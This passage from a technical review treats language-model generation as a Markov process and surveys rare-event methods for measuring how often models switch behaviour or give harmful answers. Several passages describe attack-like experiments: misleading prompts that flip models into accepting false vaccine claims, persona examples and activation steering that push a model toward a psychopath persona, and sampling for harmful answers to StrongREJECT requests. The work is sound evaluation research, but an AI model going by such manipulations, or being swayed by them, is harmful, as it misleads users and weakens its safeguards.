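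*Reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, can then make the model take these links more often. Kim and colleagues prove that a common algorithm raises ε almost to the limit in their theorem, which shortens the time to a target, while barely changing the model's other probabilities. The reward goes to any link that leads out of a cluster, whether or not it brings the conclusion nearer.

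*Distillation* trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Here the small model learns only the moves between clusters, which takes about K² parameters instead of (KM)². In rescaled time, it reaches any cluster in a number of steps at most proportional to K, regardless of ε. The proof also assumes that all hard links into a cluster arrive at the same assertion.

Kim and colleagues prove a negative result that matters more for measurement. Their task has an answer that depends on which hard steps a path contains. A learner given only the path and its immediate surroundings cannot solve it in polynomial time, because a rare link between clusters can look exactly like a rare link within one. If the same is true of real text, an improbable sentence does not by itself show that a model has left a basin. One would have to follow the text further to see whether it returns to the basin.

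Kim and colleagues proved all these results for what they call a toy model. The "pretrained model" in it is a table with one weight for each pair of assertions, and the main text contains no measurements of language models. They argue that the toy model is relevant because it reproduces the known benefits of search, reinforcement learning and distillation in real reasoning models. This is weak evidence for metastability, because these methods could help real models for many other reasons.

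Other theorists accept the simplification but disagree about which parts of it matter. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) builds on Kim and colleagues' work. It acknowledges that Markov chains cannot perfectly capture how a language model generates text but defends their use, arguing that conclusions drawn from them often extend to processes with memory.

In *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) instead question the assumption that the transition rules stay the same, allowing each of T reasoning steps to have its own transition matrix. If all steps share one matrix, the number of example texts needed to learn the right answers falls roughly as 1/T, because each text provides T examples of the same rule. If the matrices differ, this reduction is no longer guaranteed. Their tests on synthetic tasks agree with this. Pooling early and late steps to estimate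 a single transition matrix likewise relies on the steps sharing one.

Kim and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as a change to the probabilities on a fixed graph. But *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) argues that the mapping from text to concepts itself changes during such training, so one cannot reliably follow the same nodes throughout. It proposes defining a state as a set of histories with indistinguishable futures. Such states have the Markov property by definition, but someone still has to find them in a real model.

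### Four regimes in the hidden states

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, look for long-lived states inside the network. They recorded the final-layer vector at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 reasoning texts from eight models and seven benchmarks (the abstract says seven benchmarks, but the data section lists eight). These vectors typically have more than 2,000 coordinates, so they kept only the 40 directions with the most variance, which account for about half of the total variance. They present this projection as a practical approximation and do not claim that the motion stays within it.

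They first fitted one linear rule that predicts each sentence's vector from the previous one. It explained about 51% of the variance, and its errors fell into several clumps. Standard criteria for choosing the number of clumps favoured four. Carson and Reisizadeh interpret these as regimes of reasoning, such as breaking down the problem, assembling the answer, exploring or being stuck in a failure loop, and they compare the regimes to the wells of a potential. Their full model is

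h(t+1) = h(t) + V(M_z Vᵀh(t) + b_z) + noise.

Here h is the vector and V contains the 40 directions. The current regime z sets the drift, through M_z and b_z, and the size of the noise. The regime switches from sentence to sentence as a Markov chain.

On held-out texts, this model explained about 68% of the variance in the next vector. In a separate comparison, the full model scored 74% and a version with a single regime scored 58%. A model fitted to Llama-2-70B on grade-school mathematics scored 73% on that task, 65% on another task with the same language model, and 48% on the same mathematics with Mistral-7B. The regimes are therefore partly specific to the language model.

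The 68% may be too high, because the estimate of the current regime used to predict the next vector may have drawn on later vectors. Carson and Reisizadeh define this estimate as depending only on the vectors so far, but they obtained it with forward–backward inference, which ordinarily uses later vectors too.

Even taken at face value, better prediction is not evidence that the process stays in one regime for long. The four clumps are in the prediction errors, so they describe how the vector moved, not where it was. The same clumps would appear if the model drew a new regime at random for every sentence. The data are also poorly suited to detecting long stays, because 40,000 transitions from 9,800 texts is about four per text. Carson and Reisizadeh removed the smallest movements before fitting, and these may be the steps in which the process stayed where it was. They assume that the regimes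 switch as a Markov chain, but they report neither the fitted switching probabilities nor how long each regime lasts.

Their second experiment comes closer to showing two basins. They had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B produce about 3,000 texts of some 50 sentences each on topics such as vaccination, with misleading prompts inserted in some of them. After each step, they asked the model whether a false claim was true. The texts tended either to stay near full rejection or to switch sharply to near full acceptance. A version of the switching model with three regimes predicted which side a text would be on at the end with an accuracy of 88% for Llama and 85% for Gemma. (The scores of the simpler methods differ between the paper's text and its table, so the size of the advantage is unclear.)

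That prediction resembles a committor with a deadline, although it concerns the final position rather than which side the text reaches first. But the experimenters caused the switches by inserting prompts at chosen steps, so the experiment does not measure how often the text would escape a long-lived state spontaneously.

### Chains fitted to reasoning steps

Several groups have divided reasoning texts into steps, sorted the steps into a few categories and counted the transitions between them. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used an algorithm to find five clusters in the hidden states of three models. Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *PRISM*, took the steps of four reasoning models on four benchmarks and had another language model label each one as setup, computation, verification or final answer. The table compares how these studies and the two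 works discussed earlier treat the main assumptions.

| Work | States | Markov property | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Clusters of assertions | Assumed | About M/ε steps, by construction |
| Carson and Reisizadeh | Clumps of prediction errors | Assumed | Not reported |
| Yu and colleagues | Clusters of hidden-state summaries | Assumed | Not reported |
| Chang and colleagues | Four types of step | Tested, and a longer memory fits better | 1.7 to 3.5 steps, calculated from their transition table |

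Yu and colleagues summarise each step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of a matrix that accumulates over all the steps so far, and cluster these summaries. Adding a step can never lower any of the eigenvalues, which makes it hard for a text to return to a state it has left. They report that the clusters appear in a consistent order and take this as support for their interpretation, but the method would tend to produce such an order even if the interpretation were wrong. In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same clustering method, with seven clusters, and again assume an ordinary (first-order) Markov chain.

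Chang and colleagues publish their transition matrix, so one can check it for long-lived states. The most persistent category is computation, which follows itself 71.5% of the time. In a Markov chain, that gives an average stay of 1/(1 − 0.715), or 3.5 steps. The average for each of the other three categories is below two steps. The two slowest time scales implied by the matrix's eigenvalues are about 1.3 and 0.9 steps. By the standard of the last section, the matrix shows no time-scale separation.

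Chang and colleagues nevertheless find that failed attempts get trapped in verification, but the difference in their figures is small. In failed attempts, a verification step is followed by another verification step 4.5 percentage points more often than in successful ones, which lengthens the average visit to verification by less than a fifth of a step.

None of this refutes Kim and colleagues' theory, because the labels identify types of activity rather than ideas. A model could alternate between computing and checking for a hundred steps while stuck on the same wrong approach, and the labels would still show rapid movement. Testing the theory would require labeling each step by its approach and measuring how long each approach lasts.

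The same data do count against the Markov property for these labels. Chang and colleagues compared chains with different lengths of memory using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The best was a second-order chain, in which the next label depends on the last two. Verification follows a computation step 14.7% of the time on average, but 27.1% of the time when verification also preceded that step. The basin label in the one-door chain has the same kind of memory. Some of the memory in the reasoning labels may come from pooling data across models. If some models check their work often and others seldom, a recent check suggests that the text came from a model that checks often, so the pooled data would show memory even if each model followed a first-order chain.

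*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) reaches a more favourable result with a different set of states. A first-order chain has a better BIC than a second-order chain in the large majority of runs with reasoning models. The paper also applies the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, and the two-step predictions fit better than they do for shuffled versions of the same sequences. However, shuffling destroys all dependence between steps, and a sequence of independent draws is already a Markov chain, so a low error relative to shuffled data does not rule out longer memory. The evidence for a first-order chain therefore comes mainly from the BIC comparison.

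*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) studies *agents*, language models that carry out tasks by taking actions. It treats the Markov property and unchanging rules as assumptions to test before pooling the counts. It compares first- and second-order chains, and it uses the times when runs end to look for drift in the chance of exit. If either check fails, it recommends splitting the data. Its chains end in success or failure, so the probability of success from each state is a committor.

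*Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations* (2026) keeps the idea of sustained modes but drops the assumption that exits from them are memoryless. It separates brief operations from the modes that contain them and models how long a mode has lasted and what happened before. It draws partly on the *hidden semi-Markov model*, in which the chance of leaving a state can depend on the time already spent there. Under such a model, a text could have long-lived states without the constant escape rate that Kim and colleagues' theory predicts.

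## The view that a growing context breaks the assumptions

The chains fitted in the last section describe a text by a few labels, and a text can leave a label and return to it later. The full context never recurs, because it grows with every token. Farid points out that the usual results on stationary distributions therefore do not apply directly to generation.

The Markov property of the full context guarantees little, since any process becomes Markovian if its state includes its entire history.

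### What fails when no state recurs

The committor is still well defined when the context grows. The possible continuations of a text form a branching tree, and one can compute the committor by applying the averaging rule backwards from the finished texts at the ends of the branches. It is harder to estimate from ordinary transcripts, because a long context rarely occurs in more than one of them. An observer therefore has to group contexts that look similar or resample from each one.

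A quasi-stationary distribution stays the same from step to step among the runs that have not yet left a state. No distribution over whole contexts can do this when every run gains one token per step, because the contexts keep getting longer. The proof that exits are memoryless relies on a quasi-stationary distribution, so it does not cover this case. The chance of leaving might still be constant, but someone would have to measure it.

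These failures concern individual contexts. A process can stay in a set of contexts for a long time without repeating any of them, as when a model writes a thousand tokens about cooking. So Farid holds that it still makes sense to ask which sets of contexts trap the process and for how long. Nobody appears to defend the stronger conclusion that rare-event theory is useless for generation.

### A finite window gives a finite chain

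*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to recover the standard theorems. A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, its *context window*. The paper treats generation as a Markov chain whose states are all sequences of one or more tokens that fit in the window. Each new token lengthens the sequence until the window is full, and after that each new token pushes out the oldest. The model has no access to the dropped tokens, so the probabilities of the next token depend only on the sequence in the window.

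With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Each state has two possible successors. For example, 011 leads to 110 or 111. The six shorter sequences are *transient*, meaning that the process leaves them and cannot return. The eight full windows form a class that the process never leaves once it enters.

Zekri and colleagues prove that this chain has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from any prompt. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states the general conditions for chains of this kind: every context must be able to reach every other eventually, and the chain must not cycle with a fixed period. At any positive temperature, the model gives every token some probability, and three new tokens replace the whole window, so any full window can lead to any other in exactly three steps. The window 000 can also follow itself,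 which rules out a fixed cycle. Many samplers set the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero, which can violate the first condition. Ordinary generation also stops at an end-of-text marker, whereas this chain runs forever.

The proof includes a limit on how long the prompt can matter. After n steps, the probability of being in any given state differs from its long-run value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/W⌋ − 1),

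where ⌊n/W⌋ is the number of complete windows written so far. The number ε is the smallest probability, over all pairs of full windows, of getting from one to the other in W steps. A longer window slows the guaranteed convergence because n counts only in units of W.

Temperature acts through ε. If a token's score is 5 below the highest, the sampler picks it 0.08 times as often as the top token at temperature 2, 0.007 times as often at temperature 1, and about one seventy-billionth as often at temperature 0.2. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on a string of 40 binary digits and computed its full 14-state transition matrix. The chain converged after 30 steps at temperature 2 and after 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it had not converged after a million steps.

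### The size of the finite chain

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context window of 1,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1000 possible full windows, or about 10^4699. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues estimate that about 10^9632 transitions have non-zero probability, while the training text contains 5 × 10^11 tokens.

The convergence bound is no more useful at this scale. From any starting window, the probabilities of all 10^4699 windows add up to 1, so the smallest of them cannot exceed 10^−4699. With ε that small, the bound takes more than 10^4701 tokens to fall to a third of its initial value. In a plot that compares the toy model with real language models, Zekri and colleagues set ε to one in a million, which is impossible for a model with this vocabulary and window. This does not prove that real models converge slowly. If a model ignored its context and drew each token independently,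 its window would stop depending on the starting window after exactly 1,000 tokens, but the bound would still take more than 10^4701 tokens to fall by the same amount.

In practice, an exact window recurs only when a text has been repeating itself for longer than the window. Otherwise, recurrence is meaningful in practice only for a projection, such as the last few tokens or the current topic. A text shorter than the window never reaches the recurrent part of the chain. In the transient part, every step leads to a longer sequence, so all the eigenvalues of its transition matrix are zero and the formula for implied time scales yields no time scales. Slow motion would therefore not appear in the eigenvalues even if the model stayed on one topic throughout.

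Projections recur, but their transition probabilities may change. Zekri and colleagues gave language models long sequences from randomly generated three-state Markov chains and compared the models' predictions with the true transition probabilities. The predictions improved as the sequence grew, and for Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, the error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sequence length. An observer who recorded only the current symbol would see the same three states recur, but the probabilities the model assigned to them would keep changing as it learned.

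### Evidence that crosses a threshold

This change of behaviour in response to the prompt, with the weights fixed, is called *in-context learning*. It suggests an alternative explanation for abrupt switches. Kramers' particle stays in one valley until an unusual run of noise carries it over the barrier. A language model might instead switch because evidence for a different behaviour accumulates steadily in its context until it outweighs the model's initial tendency.

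Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured such a switch in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make various statements. Before each question, they placed up to 128 example answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then recorded the probability that the model's own answer would fit the persona.

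Their model treats this probability as a degree of belief. If p is the probability and N the number of examples, the log-odds are

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b + γ N^(1−α).

Here b is the initial preference, which is negative for an unlikely persona. The strength of the evidence is γ, and α makes each further example count for less. The behaviour crosses the halfway point at

N\* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

If b = −8, γ = 1.6 and α = 0.5, then p is 4% after 9 examples, 17% after 16, 50% after 25, 83% after 36 and 96% after 49. The evidence grows smoothly, but most of the change in behaviour happens between the 16th and the 36th example.

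Bigelow and colleagues could also move the switch by adding a vector associated with the persona to the model's activations. This technique, called *activation steering*, adds a constant to the log-odds in their equation. In the example above, raising b from −8 to −6.4 moves the crossover from 25 examples to 16. Across five personas, the equation's predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97.

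This is good evidence that a context can predictably change the rules of a projected process, but weaker evidence about spontaneous switches. The experimenters wrote the examples, all of which pointed towards the persona, so no switch had to wait for a chance event. Bigelow and colleagues also report that their equation fits averages better than individual cases, and a smooth average can hide sudden switches that happen at different times.

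When the model writes the text itself, the averaging rule prevents steady evidence from giving the committor a predictable trend across sampled continuations. If the text is likely to push the model towards B, the committor already includes that push. Evidence can still build up predictably and affect the next answer, or the timing of a switch that is bound to happen.

### What each mechanism predicts about timing

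One can distinguish the two mechanisms by sampling many continuations from the same prompt and recording when each one switches. For example, two processes might both switch after 100 tokens on average. The first has a 1% chance of switching at every token. In the second, each token has a 50% chance of supplying a piece of evidence, and the process switches at the 50th piece.

| | Constant chance of escape | Evidence reaching a threshold |
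|---|---|---|
| Mean switching time (tokens) | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation (tokens) | about 100 | 10 |
| Switched within 10 tokens | 10% | none |
| Not yet switched after 150 tokens | 22% | less than 0.01% |
| If not switched by token 90, switches in the next 20 | 18% | about 82% |

The last row suggests a direct test, which is to cut off a run shortly before it switches and sample new continuations from that point. If the chance of escape is constant, the continuations take about as long to switch as fresh runs do, whereas most of them switch soon if the switch results from accumulation.

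Switching times should not be pooled across prompts. If one prompt starts near the threshold and another far from it, the combined times will be widely spread even though each prompt's times are tightly clustered. The two mechanisms can also act together. Accumulating evidence might gradually lower a barrier that the process still crosses by chance. The escape rate would then rise over time, but individual switches would remain unpredictable.

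### Single tokens and narrow windows

Some switches seem too sudden to come from gradual accumulation. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took answers written by GPT-3.5 and sampled many new continuations from every token, including some that began with a plausible alternative token. The share of continuations that end in a given answer in effect estimates the committor at that point. For one factual question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34, when the distribution collapsed onto a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Bigelow and colleagues found such *forking tokens* in many texts, and some were just punctuation marks.

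A jump at one token is more consistent with a chance event than with a slow build-up. But it does not show that the process had been in a long-lived state, or that the chance of a jump was the same at every token. The same work uses survival analysis to estimate, at each token, how likely the sampler is to pick an alternative that changes the outcome. This method allows that likelihood to vary along the text.

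Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, explain sudden shifts without invoking barriers or thresholds. They delete the last part of a finished text and let the model write a new ending. If the text is a story about a cat, it usually remains one after a short deletion, but it may become a story about a dog if the deletion reaches back past the cat's first appearance. When moving the cut by only a few positions changes the outcome, they call those positions a *critical window*.

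Li, Karan and Chen prove that critical windows arise whenever generation narrows from a large group of possible texts to a smaller one within a few steps. The proof makes no assumption about the distribution of texts and doesn't require generation to stay in one state for a long time beforehand, so an abrupt change of outcome is poor evidence for metastability on its own. In tests on three models and seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, the windows often coincided with failures in problem solving. If narrowing explains these abrupt changes, their timing should depend on where the possible texts diverge, such as the line that determines which method a solution uses, and not on how long the model has been writing.

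### How steadily models accumulate evidence

*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) tested the belief equation on walks through a network of 16 words. Some stretches of the context followed a grid and others a ring, and Llama-3.1-8B had to predict a valid next word. The model needed a longer context before it followed the grid when a larger share of the walks followed the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret this as competition between two beliefs. But their equation counts only the tokens from the relevant network, so halving the grid's share would double the required context even without competition.

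Researchers disagree about what causes the sharp improvement on such tasks. Arditi attributes it to *induction heads*, parts of the model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model combines copying with a representation of the whole network. In one experiment, they transplanted activations from a run on one network into a run on the other. In late layers, this raised the scores of valid next words even for connections that had never appeared in the second run's context. The dispute makes little difference to rare-event theory because, in either case, the same current word leads to different next-word probabilities early and late in the context.

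Models do not always add up evidence as evenly as the threshold picture suggests. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. The right method is to keep a running difference that gives every letter equal weight. When the models answered directly, the last few letters counted far more than the rest, and in most conditions the models did no better than an uninformed guess. When they could reason in writing first, they weighted the letters almost equally. In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models recounted the letters, which suggests that they had not kept a usable total. Direct answers also got worse over ten successive games with feedback, although the models grew more confident.

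If recent tokens dominate, the influence of old evidence fades, and a short run of one-sided text may make a model switch. That would be more like a chance escape than a steady approach to a threshold. Bigelow and colleagues' persona examples cannot show which of these occurs, because the examples never conflicted with one another.

Longer and more natural contexts also change behaviour. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports shifts in models' stated beliefs and behaviour after debates, attempts at persuasion, extended reading and research. It measured these shifts immediately after the context built up, and leaves open how long they last and whether later exchanges reverse them.

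## The view that outcome probabilities suffice without long-lived states

The first two views disagree about why a text changes course, but someone who only wants to know how often a model gives a harmful answer doesn't have to settle that. For a fixed model, sampler, outcome and token budget, every partial text has a definite probability of ending in that outcome. One can estimate it by sampling continuations and counting how many end that way, as Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues did at forking tokens. The count estimates the same probability whether or not the text was in a long-lived state.

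Many of the outcomes people worry about are rare, which makes their probabilities hard to estimate by direct sampling. With N independent texts and an outcome of probability p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(Np), so a million texts give an error of about 32% when p is one in 100,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, even a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times daily.

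### A committor with a deadline

The *finite-horizon committor* q(x,n) is the probability that a process in state x, with n steps left, reaches B before A and within those n steps. It is 1 in B and 0 in A. With no steps left it is also 0 everywhere outside B. For any other state, the averaging rule still holds, but the process has only n − 1 steps left after its next move:

q(x,n) = Σ_y P(x,y) q(y,n−1).

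One starts from n = 0 and works upwards instead of solving a set of equations together. The answer is unique even for a process that might otherwise continue forever.

For the man who walks between home (A) and the bar (B) by tossing a fair coin, the rule gives these values:

| Steps left | q(1,n) | q(2,n) | q(3,n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
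| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| No deadline | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

State 2 is two steps below the target. With two steps left, both tosses must send the man towards the bar, which has probability 1/4. With four steps left, he can also make one wrong turn, on the first or second toss, and recover. Each of those two sequences has probability 1/16, which raises the total from 1/4 to 3/8. Because the probability depends on the number of steps left, the state must include that number as well as the man's position.

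A deadline also adds a third possible result. With four steps left, the man at state 2 has a 3/8 probability of reaching the bar, a 3/8 probability of reaching home and a 1/4 probability of still walking at the deadline.

For generated text, x is the context. If the prompt and the token budget are fixed, the length of the full context determines how many tokens remain. A summary such as "the model is comparing two recipes" omits this information, so one has to add n to it.

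Most studies of rare outputs classify them by testing the finished text, not by which set the text reaches first. There is then no A, and q(x,0) is 1 if the finished text x passes the test and 0 if it fails. The averaging rule stays the same. If a model states a wrong answer and then corrects it, a test of the finished text may count this as a success, but a first-arrival rule would not.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

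Weighted ensemble sampling estimates a small probability by spending more computation on the partial texts that look most likely to lead to the outcome. Huber and Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other, and Liu and colleagues believe they are the first to use it for language models. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start N copies of the prompt, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every copy by a few tokens with its usual sampler. The weights do not change.
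3. Sort the copies into bins along a coordinate meant to track how close each one is to the outcome.
4. For each bin, add up the weights to get a total W and choose a new number of copies n. Draw n copies from the bin with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and give each a weight of W/n.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the texts are finished, then add up the weights of those that show the outcome.

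Step 4 splits copies in sparsely filled bins and merges them in crowded ones. Suppose four copies of a story have weight 1/4 each, and after a few tokens one has turned threatening while three remain harmless. If each bin should hold two copies, the threatening story becomes two copies with weight 1/8 each. Two draws from the three harmless stories replace them, with weight 3/8 each, so at least one of the originals disappears. The weights still add up to 1. If one of the threatening copies ends up toxic and nothing else does, the estimated probability of a toxic story is 1/8.

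The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true probability. A copy with weight w has a chance w/W of being the parent in each of n draws, and each draw carries weight W/n. The expected weight of its descendants is therefore

n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w.

The result does not depend on the bin's total or the chosen number of copies. Extending the texts does not change the expected committor either, because of the averaging rule. The sum of each text's weight times its committor therefore has the same average at every stage. This sum starts as the probability of the outcome from the prompt and ends as the estimate.

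This argument works for any bins and any number of copies, provided that each choice uses only information available at that stage. It requires no assumptions about basins, time-scale separation or reversibility. Liu and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman that does not require the Markov property either.

### What a poor coordinate costs

A poor coordinate makes individual estimates more variable. Liu and colleagues show that one round of splitting and merging adds a variance of

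Σ_b (W_b² / n_b) V_b,

where V_b is the variance of the committor among the copies in bin b. If every bin contains only texts with equal committors, this step adds no variance.

For example, take two partial texts with weight 1/2 each and committors of 0.02 and 0, so that the true probability is 0.01. A good coordinate puts them in separate bins with one copy each, and both survive. If the coordinate doesn't separate them, they share a bin, and resampling draws from it twice. A quarter of the time both draws pick the first text, and the surviving copies represent a probability of 0.02. Another quarter of the time both pick the second, and the copies represent 0. Otherwise one copy of each survives, and they represent 0.01. The average is still 0.01, but the variance is 0.00005, as the formula predicts.

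The extension step adds its own variance, which depends on how many copies each bin has. A bad allocation of copies can therefore make the method less accurate than direct sampling with the same number of texts.

The coordinate only has to group texts with similar committors, not estimate the committor itself. Chemists require much more of a reaction coordinate when they use it to model rates. A hidden representation could therefore be useful here even if it does not predict the outcome on its own. The next section discusses this possibility.

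### Hidden representations as coordinates

The obvious coordinate is the score that defines the outcome, such as a toxicity rating. Early in a text this score is not very informative, because a story that will turn toxic may not yet contain anything toxic. Liu and colleagues therefore sort early partial texts by the model's hidden representations and switch to the score later. Changing coordinates does not bias the estimate.

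Liu and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M, a four-layer model that writes children's stories. The outcome was a story whose toxicity score exceeded a set threshold after 20 new tokens. In each run, they used 14,336 copies and sorted them every four tokens. For the hidden coordinates, they took vectors from a chosen layer, reduced them to 32 dimensions and grouped them into 12 clusters.

The table gives their results for a prompt in which a girl tries to open an old cabinet. The last column is the number of direct samples needed to match the accuracy of one weighted copy. In the first three rows, the switch to the score comes after eight tokens.

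| Coordinate | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Relative error | Runs that found no toxic story | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer, averaged over tokens | 1.29 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Third and final layers, latest token | 1.25 | 1.0% | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Third layer, latest token | 1.19 | 4.3% | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Score throughout | 1.86 | 49.7% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 | 72.8% | 91.2% | 0.18 |

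The relative errors compare each mean with a reference of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, which comes from 1,048,576 direct samples. That is only about 13 toxic stories, so the reference itself has a standard error of about 28%. The means for the better coordinates are uncertain by about a quarter as well. An error of 1.0% is therefore indistinguishable from one of 4.3%, and even the 49.7% for the score alone could be chance. (The number of runs is also unclear. The paper reports 40, but 2.9% of 40 is not a whole number of runs, whereas all five percentages in that column fit 34.)

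The efficiency column is better evidence because it measures the spread between runs. By this measure, the best hidden coordinate is about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and the score alone is less efficient than direct sampling. The method helps much more with finding toxic stories than with estimating their probability. A direct run of 14,336 texts would contain one only about 16% of the time, whereas the best coordinate found one in 97% of runs. But those stories have very uneven weights, so the standard deviation of a single estimate is still about 1.6 times the true probability.

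No layer was best for all four prompts that Liu and colleagues tried. The average over the final layer was the most consistent, with errors of 10.0%, 4.2% and 3.7% on the first three. The score alone had an error of 0.6% on one prompt and between 42% and 88% on the others. Random bins sometimes gave a mean close to the reference, as an unbiased method should, but on several prompts most runs found nothing.

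In a second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B received harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and an automatic evaluator scored its answers of up to 256 tokens. Each of five runs had 1,024 copies. For three requests with direct rates of 2.59%, 3.79% and 0.25%, the hidden coordinate gave relative errors of 13.9%, 15.8% and 25.6%, at most about half the errors from the score alone.

These outcomes are common enough for direct sampling to work fairly well. If the reported spreads are standard deviations between runs, as they are in the story experiment, the paper's formula gives efficiencies of about 0.9, 0.6 and 5. Weighted sampling would then be more efficient than direct sampling only for the rarest of the three outcomes. These efficiencies are uncertain because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

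Weighted texts can also be reused if the definition of the outcome changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after a run and re-scored the stored stories. At the lowest threshold, the estimate based on the final layer was within 1.2% of the reference. Two rival methods train a separate sampler to produce the original outcome more often and then correct for this. Their estimates were about 60% too low because their samplers seldom produced the stories that only the new definition included.

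### Path sampling of whole texts

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use transition path sampling, another method from chemistry. It edits finished texts instead of managing a population of partial ones. Each step picks a random position in the current text, keeps everything before it and lets the model rewrite the rest. If the score changes from φ to φ′, the sampler accepts the new version with probability

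min(1, exp(−λ(φ′ − φ))).

The bias λ determines which scores the sampler favours. With λ = −1, it accepts every rewrite that raises the score, but only 14% of those that lower it by 2. In the long run, it visits texts in proportion to their probability under the model multiplied by exp(−λφ). Dorman and colleagues run it at several values of λ, then reweight the combined texts to recover their original probabilities. The basic method needs only completions from the model, so it also works on models available only through an API.

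They applied it to TinyStories-8M with a fixed prompt about a rhinoceros, 100 new tokens and a temperature of 1. One of their two scores was the log-probability of the text. The other was a readability index,

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43,

which is roughly the school grade needed to understand a text. A high value is a kind of failure for a model that writes for small children. For each score, path sampling and direct sampling generated about 400 million tokens. Path sampling gave estimates for texts orders of magnitude rarer than any that direct sampling could measure.

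The least readable stories were often very repetitive. One repeated "ru" dozens of times in a row, which the index treats as one very long word. The model assigned some of these texts a high probability, although nothing like them appeared in its training data. Such a text might count as a long-lived repetition loop under the first view, but its estimated probability does not depend on whether it is one.

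In path sampling, a later rewrite can undo an earlier one, so the chain of edits satisfies detailed balance even though generation does not. But path sampling also assumes that the chain runs long enough to explore all the texts that matter, and the chain can get stuck. A rewrite from an early position tends to produce an ordinary story, which a strongly biased sampler rejects, while a rewrite from a late position changes little. The sampler can therefore have long-lived states even if generation has none.

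Dorman and colleagues take several precautions against this. They increase the bias gradually, discard the first tenth of each run and drop biases at which a standard convergence test fails. They also cap the readability index at 15, partly because a few texts with both an extreme index and a high probability made acceptance rates very low. Doubling the length of the runs still changed some estimates in the tails by nearly their full size, so Dorman and colleagues regard those estimates as probably correct to an order of magnitude.

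The score must also guide the sampler toward the outcome. If it is zero for almost every text, most rewrites leave it unchanged, so it can't be used to identify which ones bring the outcome closer. Dorman and colleagues say that such cases require a substitute score that varies smoothly and correlates with the outcome. The method is therefore easier to apply to readability than to a yes-or-no question such as whether a text reveals a password.

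Their estimates are of the outcome's probability starting from one prompt with the whole budget left. The weighted ensemble also gives a noisy estimate of the committor at each intermediate text, calculated from the weights of that text's successful descendants.

### Committors in masked diffusion language models

The two sampling methods above estimate what happens under one sampler, while Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys use committors to compare two samplers in *Commitment Before Realization* (2026). They study *masked diffusion language models*, which start with a row of blank positions and fill them in, in no set order, over a fixed number of steps. The state is the partly filled text, and the number of steps sets the deadline. Zhou and colleagues assume the Markov property and note that if the sampler uses more of the past, one can add that history to the state.

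These models often use *classifier-free guidance*. At each step, the model computes token scores once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. This strengthens the prompt's influence but doubles the computation.

Zhou and colleagues define two probabilities that the finished text will meet a requirement, such as containing certain words. The base committor q⁰ is the probability if all remaining steps run without guidance, and the guided committor q^g is the probability if they all run with it. The difference q^g − q⁰ is the remaining value of guidance. The *commitment horizon* is the earliest step such that turning guidance off at that step, or at any later one, lowers the success rate by no more than a chosen tolerance.

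For weak guidance, they also derive how much one guided step changes the expected base committor:

change ≈ w × Cov(δ, q⁰).

Here w is the strength of guidance, and δ is the amount by which guidance favours each possible next state. The covariance is taken over the possible next states and is positive when guidance favours those with higher committors. Suppose two equally likely next states have committors of 0.2 and 0.6, and δ is −1 for the first and +1 for the second. The covariance is 0.2, so a strength of 0.1 should raise the expected committor by 0.02, and the exact calculation gives about the same result. At a strength of 2, which Zhou and colleagues use in their main experiments, the formula predicts a rise of 0.4 but the true rise is 0.19, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

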